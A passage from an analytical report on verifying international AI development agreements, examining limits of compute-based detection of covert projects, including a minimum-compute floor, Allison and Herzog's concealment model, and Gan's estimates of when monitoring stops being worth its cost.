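Work spread over several sites weakens facility size as a measure, because *R* then describes the whole project while *F* describes a single building.

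### A requirement that stops falling or rises

The fixed rates also imply that the compute requirement falls forever, but there may be a minimum amount of compute below which no algorithm can produce a dangerous capability. If that minimum is above the detection floor, the crossover never happens. Nobody knows what the minimum is, so a forecaster could only include it as another uncertain input.

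Allison and Herzog's model has a comparable limit on how well countries can hide weapons programmes. With the largest investment in detection and slow progress in concealment, concealment overtakes detection in their equations a few months after the ten years they simulate. They give the crossing time as infinite, although their simulation only rules out a crossing within those ten years. A forecast of no crossover should therefore specify the period it covers.

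If a covert project has to keep up with the best open systems, the compute it needs may rise as those systems grow, and the crossover may never come. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that watching the actors with the most compute may be enough if the goal concerns only the highest capabilities at a given time. Applying the formula to such a goal with a threefold algorithmic gain would predict a monitoring failure that never happens.

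### Detection that comes too late

Inspectors may find a project too late for their government to respond. On that basis, Gan calculates a different deadline, after which the agreement is no longer worth supporting because monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, so deterring it takes more monitoring.

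In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth supporting 18.9 months into the pause, when the time a cheating country needs to catch up has fallen to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this point moves to 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth supporting even at the start. Joint safety research that each side can verify moves the point to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

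These figures assume particular payoffs and compute that doubles every six months, so, like the 2.8 years, they are not a forecast. But they show that an agreement could fail while every covert site was still large enough to find. Gan's example also keeps the cost of monitoring fixed, and the limit would come sooner if searching gets more expensive as sites shrink.
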